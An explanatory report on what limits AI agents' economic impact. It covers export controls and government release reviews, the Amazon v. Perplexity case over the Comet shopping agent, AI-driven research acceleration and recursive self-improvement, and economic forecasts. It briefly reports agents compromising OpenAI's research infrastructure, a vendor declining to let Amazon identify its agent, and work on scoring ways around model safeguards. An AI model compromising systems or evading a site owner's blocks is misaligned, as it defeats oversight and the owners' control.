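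The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of a model's ability to attack and defend computers. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

The order rules out reading its framework as a mandatory licensing system. But that clause limits only what the framework authorises, and the government acted against Fable under its separate powers over exports.

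Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary in name only. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after seeing the government cut off a competitor's models. News reports then described the government giving OpenAI "the green light" for a wide release. Conner's think tank opposes the administration, and we can't know what OpenAI would have done without the example of Fable. Still, a company that waits for government approval before releasing a product is acting as if it needs a licence.

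Much of the criticism concerns the lack of rules rather than the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the June order to Anthropic "a standardless export letter". Anthropic points out that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so the government could withdraw any model if one narrow way around the safeguards is enough to justify it.

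Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a standard for judging methods of getting around a model's safeguards. It would score each method on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

The administration reportedly finished its own framework in early August but hadn't published it by 13 October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Developers and customers therefore can't tell from public rules how long the next model will take to reach them. Stronger models, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, have come out since June, which suggests the system delays models rather than stopping them, though there is no public information on whether it delayed these two.

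### Renting chips in another country

A laboratory also needs access to computing power to train models and run them for users. US export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from avoiding the restrictions this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

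According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it, and laboratories train leading models on many times that number. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't get under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several of them.

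The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying US companies operating in those countries are exempt.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. Its progress might slow by less than half, though, because each release could include a year's improvements in method instead of six months' worth.

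Moonshot's estimate of the delay is a forecast for the worst case, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the government may grant some of them.

### Shopping on someone else's account

A person with a strong model still has to get it access to other people's systems. Agents usually log in with the user's own account, and the system's owner may object.

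Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Browsers normally send each website a line of text that identifies them. Amazon could have used such a line to recognise and block the assistant, but Perplexity declined to provide one, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

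Amazon sued over Comet in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It claimed that Comet made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also argued that visits by AI agents force it to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers.

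Customers had given Perplexity's Comet assistant permission to use their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had not. On 9 March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win its case because the customers' permission couldn't replace Amazon's. The court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

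On 4 August, the appeals court threw the order out. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that when the assistant shops, it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit continues in the lower court.

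The order never took effect, so the lawsuit has never legally barred Comet from Amazon. It may have discouraged other companies from building similar agents, but there is no evidence either way.

According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*, the judges limited the ruling to the facts of this case and didn't order Amazon to admit agents. The ruling therefore doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites, and Amazon can still try to detect and block them by technical means. Nobody seems to have measured how many purchases or searches fail because websites block agents either.

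The reasoning may also be weaker for agents that act more independently. A customer who asks an assistant to buy a particular kettle is plainly directing it. If she tells an agent to run her shop for a year, it may log in to hundreds of systems she has never heard of, and a court might hesitate to say that she accessed them all. Developers have good reason to want an answer, because Trump's June order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the laws it named include the one Amazon relied on.

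### Who signs the contract?

Buying a kettle for a customer is easy for an agent because she already has an account and a payment card, and she owes the money if anything goes wrong. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider the much harder request to set up a web store with $100,000 and earn $1 million. The agent would need a bank account, suppliers willing to deal with it, and access to sales records. There would also have to be a person or company that customers could sue if, for example, a toaster from the store burned down a kitchen.

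In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) ranks five steps in putting an agent to work from easiest to hardest. First, the user has to explain the task. Second, the agent has to actually try to do it. Third, it has to cope with other agents and people who respond to what it does, and fourth, it has to get information and help from them. The fifth and hardest step is getting partners, customers and regulators to permit its actions. Bryan regards only the first two steps as mainly technical, so he expects the benefits of agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years.

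Access to a company's records may not be enough to get good information. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a carmaker should buy a new component. Workers who know that the component makes their job faster may hide this, in case managers start to expect more of them. Others may try to influence the decision because their careers depend on it. The agents in *Era by Eon* had to find buried facts in a fictional company's records, but nobody at the company was trying to mislead them.

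Bryan also imagines agents negotiating a 20,000-page supply contract that covers more possibilities than any person could understand. At two minutes a page, a manager would need about four months of full-time work to read it. Bryan asks whether the manager should be liable for a contract she signed but couldn't read. Executives already sign long contracts on their lawyers' advice, and the company is normally bound whether or not they read every page, so the problem is not entirely new. It would be worse for someone running a small business alone, who might have to pay for the agent's mistakes herself.

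The supplier has to know that the agent represents the carmaker. Hadfield and Koh propose ways to give agents a legal identity, and Bryan agrees that if agents can place orders, the law must tie each agent to an owner. The simplest arrangement would be to hold the owner responsible for whatever the agent signs, as a company is responsible for what its purchasing staff sign.

More radically, the law could let an agent own money and sign contracts in its own name. Bryan compares this to creating legal institutions for large companies, which can do both. An agent with this status could trade without waiting for a person to sign, but someone it harmed might recover no more than the money it held. Suppliers would probably ask for a guarantee from a person or company, so the agent would again need an owner to back it.

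Bryan's argument rests on reasoning and historical comparisons rather than measurements. Firms can also loosen some of these limits without any new law. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a week and a manager spends three minutes approving each one, which takes ten hours. If 180 of the orders are for less than $500, letting the agent place those without approval would cut the manager's approval time to one hour a week.

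No one knows how much work agents leave undone because they lack a login, a payment card or a signature. A firm could find out fairly cheaply by recording each time an agent stops to wait for one of these, and how long it waits.

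## Can AI agents remove the limits on their own impact?

A firm can remove many of the limits on an agent by giving it a login or a payment card, but a sufficiently capable agent might be able to remove limits itself. It could earn money to buy more computers, design a robot to run an experiment that hasn't been done, or prepare the application a regulator requires. If agents can do these things, poor access will only delay their impact, and each new model will shorten the delay.

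AI companies are the best place to test this argument. They give their agents clearly stated problems, company data and enormous computing power, and their managers want to use the agents. If the agents' impact is still limited there, institutional reluctance is unlikely to be the reason.

### Who does the research?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

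Total running time is a poor measure of what agents achieve, since an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours fixing it. OpenAI also looked at results and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write.

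Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as a measure of how much of the work AI performs. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It doesn't show how much sooner the company finished anything. If Claude led many small projects that nobody would otherwise have started, its share could rise even if the next model arrived no earlier.

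Claude also wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on a securities filing. Anthropic had put the share at more than 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025. These percentages measure how much of the code Claude wrote, not whether the code was useful or who decided that the company needed it. People also have to review the code, which has become a constraint on Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

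### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much more research this code represents. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8<sup>1/2</sup>, or about 2.8.

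If the elasticity were 0, each piece of research would need a fixed amount of code. A researcher who got code instantly would have twice as much time for everything else, so they could do twice as much research and would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much, so the elasticity must be above 0. Kwa thinks it is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on coding.

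However, the eightfold figure may include a lot of padding. METR's earlier trial suggests that developers write 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they can use AI. Agents also write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

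By the third quarter, according to Infobae, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Under Kwa's simplest formula, that would mean 6.7 times as much research per person. Measurements of the company's progress suggest a much smaller gain.

### A doubling at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a small team's 11-week examination of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that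 would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

This is good evidence that agents with excellent access can have a large effect. But outsiders can't check how close the next bottleneck is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

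Progress has also sped up this much before, when agents could do far less research. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies introduced models trained to reason at length. So a new training method may be able to nearly double the pace by itself. METR thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI's help in late 2025.

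### The feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI's contribution to AI research could make AI progress accelerate by itself. Their model begins with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a company needs less computing power to train an AI to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700.

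Better efficiency affects later improvements in two ways. It can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage by which 1% more efficiency directly changes the rate of new improvements, *b* is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI raises that rate, and *c* is the percentage by which 1% more efficiency raises AI's capability.

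The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to current efficiency. Once efficiency has doubled, each month's improvement has to more than double for the growth rate to rise.

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition and measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an AI model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. That would lead to about 15% more efficiency, which would add roughly one more point, and so on.

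The actual productivity gain seems to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives about that fourfold increase. At that rate, one extra point leads to a further gain of about 0.6 of a point, which leads to another 0.3, and the total levels off at a little over two points.

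This safety margin is smaller than it seems. The 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth much more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and probably too high, and research effort may now be growing faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

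### Chips, data and judgement

Even a loop that passed the threshold could stall, because more capable AI helps research less once something else runs short. The most likely shortage is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A company with a thousand times as many artificial researchers and the same number of chips would give each of them a thousandth of the computing power.

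Estimates of how much this matters vary enormously. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if labour became five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate, by contrast, implied a speed-up of about 40 times. The last column below extends each estimate to researchers who work ten times as fast, assuming that the number of chips stays the same and that the relationship keeps the same form:

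| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Formula used by Kwa | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times | 1.5 times |

Nobody has good enough data to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips, but that would be expensive. They also suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many of either, which would be cheaper.

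AI can help overcome a shortage of chips by earning the money to buy more. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. In the formula he uses, this speeds up research by about 1.6 times even if nobody works faster. Agents can also find ways to use computing power more efficiently. But somebody still has to manufacture the chips, supply the electricity and find sites for the data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some improvements also help only in very large models, so a company may have to wait for more chips before it can benefit from them.

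A shortage of data could also slow the loop. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Agents can filter existing text and design exercises for training other models. These exercises should work best in subjects such as programming, where a computer can check the answers. They are much harder to design when the right answer depends on how a real patient or customer responds.

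The need for human judgement has so far been the easiest of these limits to reduce. At decision points in real research, Claude chose better than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about half for models released in 2025. But agents may run out of good ideas sooner than people do. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become better value than agents. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people need roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement.

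Agents will also be better at some parts of the research than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, each ending when the parts agents can't speed up become the bottleneck.

They also warn that AI progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics but not in messier work. An AI company could then solve its own access problems while a hospital still had most of the problems it has today.

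### Firms with nothing to undo

Existing firms are slow to adopt agents partly because they have to change old ways of working. A new insurer could have agents settle claims from its first day, undercut its rivals and take their customers. Nobody would then have to persuade the old firms to reorganise.

Firms already differ widely in how much they use AI. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the top 10% of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms. But this doesn't show that the heavy users are taking business from the others.

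Some trials have gone further and let an agent run a business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks worth about $15.

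A second phase later that year used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking customers and stock, and made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Because the models and the tools changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. In another trial in 2025, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running their office vending machine to give its stock away, including a games console.

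Lack of access explains little of this failure. The agents had money, suppliers and a friendly landlord, but lacked the judgement to refuse a bad deal. These models are more than a year old, so current ones may do much better. A shop in an office also avoids most obstacles a real competitor would face.

The new insurer, for example, would need a licence, enough capital to pay claims, and records of past claims, which its rivals own. Being good at handling claims wouldn't give it any of these. Even with all three, it would need time to displace the old firms. A newcomer with 1% of the market that doubled its share every year would take six years to reach 64%. A software company could grow much faster, because it needs no licence and its customers can switch in an afternoon. But some slow institutions, such as drug regulators, have no competitors for people to switch to.

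### Simulating the experiment, or building a robot to do it

An agent that lacks an experimental result could try to calculate it instead. Engineers already simulate the flow of air over a wing because they know the equations for it, but nobody has equations for what a new drug will do to a person's liver over five years. Simulating that would require patient data that nobody has collected yet. A more capable agent could still build a better simulator from existing data and use it to rule out poor drug candidates.

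Robots can carry out more real experiments, which helps most when the experiments don't depend on one another. With enough robots, a laboratory that now tests 20 compounds a month could test a thousand at once, in the time one test takes. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten one-month rounds take ten months however many robots there are, though a better agent might need only five rounds.

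Someone also has to build the robots. Suppose that a hundred robots in a factory can make another hundred in a year. If the number keeps doubling every year, there will be 800 after three years and more than 100,000 after ten. Better designs would shorten the doubling time. At that pace, a shortage of workers in laboratories and factories would look serious for several years and then disappear suddenly, unless the factory ran short of materials, electricity or land first. This is the best argument that a physical limit could be temporary, but it depends on how fast robots can make more robots.

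### Agents that fetch and apply

Agents could also obtain data they lack, for example by copying old laboratory notebooks into a database, asking hospitals for records or drafting a data-sharing agreement. They have already eased a shortage of expert help inside OpenAI, where several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen in 2026 as agents have become good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. The agents had permission to look at the systems involved, so only the experts' time was scarce.

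Approvals are harder, because an agent can prepare an application but can't approve it. Suppose an ethics committee receives 20 applications a month and can decide on 20. If agents make applying so easy that it receives 40, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after a year every new applicant has to wait 12 months. The committee could use agents to read applications faster, but that would be its decision, and its members might not want to approve a study on human beings without reading the application themselves.

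More intelligence therefore helps most when the missing input already exists, such as a fact buried in a company's files or a chip running inefficient code. It helps more slowly when people or machines have to build the missing input, as with data centres and robots. It helps least when the result depends on waiting for something to happen or on someone's consent. Even then, an agent can design a trial that needs fewer patients or make a better case to the regulator.

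### When greater ability means less access

More capable agents can also lose access because of what they can do. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, its strongest model, because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the affected research used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra had lost.

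AI companies may go further and agree in advance to hold back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on behalf of Anthropic but points out that this measure doesn't cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Under such an agreement, faster progress would bring a company to the next limit sooner, but more capable agents would get it past that limit only if they also helped people understand and monitor them.

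## What should forecasts of AI's impact assume about access?

Most AI forecasts give a date for a capability, such as the year agents will be able to write software without human help. If agents still need data, permission and willing users after that date, their impact will come later, and a forecaster has to estimate the delay.

### From a capability to an impact

A forecast of impact needs answers to four questions:

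- When will agents be able to do the work, given everything they need?
- How long after that will the first users have the data, permissions and equipment to let them do it?
- How fast will use spread from there?
- How much would change if everybody who could benefit used the agents fully? Whatever stays scarce sets this ceiling.

Use of a new technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, then slowly again. If 5% of the eventual users adopt the agents as soon as access opens, a simple version of the curve gives

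gain = *G* / (1 + 19<sup>1 − *t*/*T*</sup>)

where *G* is the gain at full use, *t* is the number of years since access opened, and *T* is the number of years it takes for half of the eventual users to adopt. The 19 is there because 5% adoption means 19 non-users for every user. That ratio falls to one to one over the first *T* years.

Suppose full use would raise output by 50%:

| Years since access opened | Adoption if half adopt in 3 years | Gain | Adoption if half adopt in 10 years | Gain |
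|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 5 | 88% | 44% | 19% | 9% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

After five years, the same agents, available on the same day, produce a gain of 44% on one path and 9% on the other. The paths are only three percentage points apart after one year, so a small early effect is weak evidence about which path the economy is on.

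A mistake about the capability date matters less here. If the agents arrived a year earlier than expected, the five-year gains would be 48% and 12%. A two-year delay before anyone got access would cut them to 25% and 6%. A twenty-year error in the capability date would make the rest of the forecast wrong too.

The ceiling on the gains matters as much as their speed. For an AI that does all remote computer work, Jones's calculation puts the ceiling at 50% if other inputs are hard to replace, and at 19% if they are even harder to replace. With the 19% ceiling, the five-year gains fall to about 17% and 3.5%.

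Recent data give a rough estimate of *T*. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 17% to 25% in about a year. At that pace, use on this curve would take about six years to grow from 5% to half, and the five-year gain would be just under a fifth. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if it hardly uses AI, so full use is probably spreading more slowly.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that each new user gains as much as the last, although the first to adopt are often those with the most to gain. It also assumes that the agents stay the same for the whole period. Better agents could raise the ceiling, and they could shorten *T* if firms are holding back because agents are unreliable.

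### *AI 2027*

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading AI company, speeds up AI research and reaches superintelligence within 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

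The scenario makes many numerical predictions, which can be checked against actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they raised this to about 75% in July. At 65%, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming has moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By "full" he means that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

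These are dates for capabilities, and they depend mostly on events inside AI companies, where agents have better access than anywhere else. The scenario did consider uptake outside those companies. It predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would "struggle to get widespread usage", which Lifland and Kokotajlo count as correct. But anyone who reads 2027 or 2029 as the date when hospitals and insurers change is assuming that a superintelligence would almost eliminate the other delays. That might be true of the delay in reading a company's files, but it is much harder to defend for an eight-year sequence of drug trials.

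### *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they attribute most of that time to adoption. The word "normal" in the title of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology", misleads people, since the essay also calls electricity and the internet normal.

Their position has become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. Even then, he doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

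Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's impact. They have also grown impatient with people who point to a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If clinical trials would delay AI-designed drugs, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. In the terms used above, they treat *T* and the delay before access as things people can shorten.

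Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that self-improvement is close. They see a widening gap between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests self-improvement may be closer than they think, although the finding concerns well-defined tasks.

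The "unless and until" condition makes the framework harder to test. If AI transformed the economy in 2030, Narayanan could say that a discontinuity had occurred and the framework no longer applied. It would help if he named in advance a result that would count as a discontinuity. One candidate might be agents writing papers that pass expert review, since his group already runs that test.

### Why not split the difference?

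In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a middle ground between the two camps is hard to find because they start from different views of the world. Someone who finds both camps persuasive may therefore struggle to make a forecast halfway between them.

A single averaged forecast can also mislead. Suppose you think adoption by half of users is equally likely to take three years or ten. Using the midpoint, six and a half years, gives a gain of about 17% after five years. But the gain would be 44% in the three-year case and 9% in the ten-year case, which averages about 27%. Neither 17% nor 27% is close to either possible outcome. A planner would do better to prepare for both outcomes and watch for signs of which is happening.

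### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast. In 2024 he estimated that over ten years AI would add at most 0.55% to US productivity and at most 0.90% to GDP.

His method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work. If AI takes over work worth 5% of output and does it 10% more cheaply, productivity rises by 0.5%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs. They estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, or roughly 5% to 14% over a decade. The different inputs make their estimate at least nine times his, though both are careful papers from the same year.

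The forecasts differ mostly in the share of work they assume AI will take over, a number that combines access and capability. It depends on what models can do, whether firms would profit from using them and how many firms have adopted them. Acemoglu concluded that most of the tasks open to AI were either of low value or ones it couldn't yet do reliably. That was a judgement about the models of the time, and models have changed a great deal since.

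He also left out AI's effect on science, because he thought large advances there unlikely within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues give this as the main reason his view differed so much from Jones's earlier work, which allowed for machines that produce new ideas. After the mathematical results of 2026, leaving science out is hard to justify. Still, few of those results have a practical use yet, and his ten-year period doesn't end until 2034.

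National statistics do not yet contradict Acemoglu. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on jobs and overall productivity, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes. Effects would also be small in the first years of an S-shaped curve. Executives expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over three years, which is two and a half times Acemoglu's limit for ten years.

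### What economists expect from a faster AI

A forecast of AI's economic impact combines predictions of how capable AI will become and how widely it will spread, and readers usually can't tell which prediction makes the number large or small. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey to separate the two predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 401 members of the public.

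They described three states of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions covered only what AI would be able to do as cheaply and reliably as people, and they warned in the instructions that regulation or technical difficulties might delay its use.

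Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Their median forecast for US growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in a typical official forecast. Assuming the rapid scenario, their forecast rose only to 3.3%. For the late 2040s, the economists forecast 3.5% growth in that scenario, with a range from 1% to 7%, while the AI experts forecast 5.3%.

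On these numbers, better news about capability should hardly change an economist's forecast. Raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% would add only about 0.3 percentage points to expected growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' written reasons, which include the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time needed to build power plants and data centres, ageing populations and trade wars. Several of these are limits on access, though ageing populations are not.

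Small differences in growth add up. If the American economy grew by 3.5% a year instead of 2.5%, it would be 25% larger in 2050. In the worked example, the slow path produces a gain of that size in ten years.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the experts' long-run forecasts statistically and found that most of the disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing Cunningham's 2025 claim, which this result contradicts, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

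That disagreement can be large. The superforecaster Bayesian Investor gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster, and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times larger. Almost all of the gap between this forecast and those of the other superforecasters comes from beliefs about what happens after the capability arrives. With the same 49% but the others' view of what rapid AI would do, Bayesian Investor would have forecast growth of about 3% a year.

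A later survey by the *Financial Times* was more optimistic but less precise. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that 54% of the 94 economists surveyed expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to get significant growth from AI within ten years. That expectation makes sense because companies can buy AI services without developing their own models, but the economists may have meant different amounts of growth by "significant".

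GDP growth is an awkward measure of AI's impact because building AI counts towards GDP even if nobody uses it. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more on investment than they did in 2026. The macroeconomists surveyed don't expect a recession soon, but they consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one. GDP could therefore fall while people's use of AI kept rising, so forecasters should specify which of these they are predicting.

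### Todd's scorecard

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what had happened. The public and the superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

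| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
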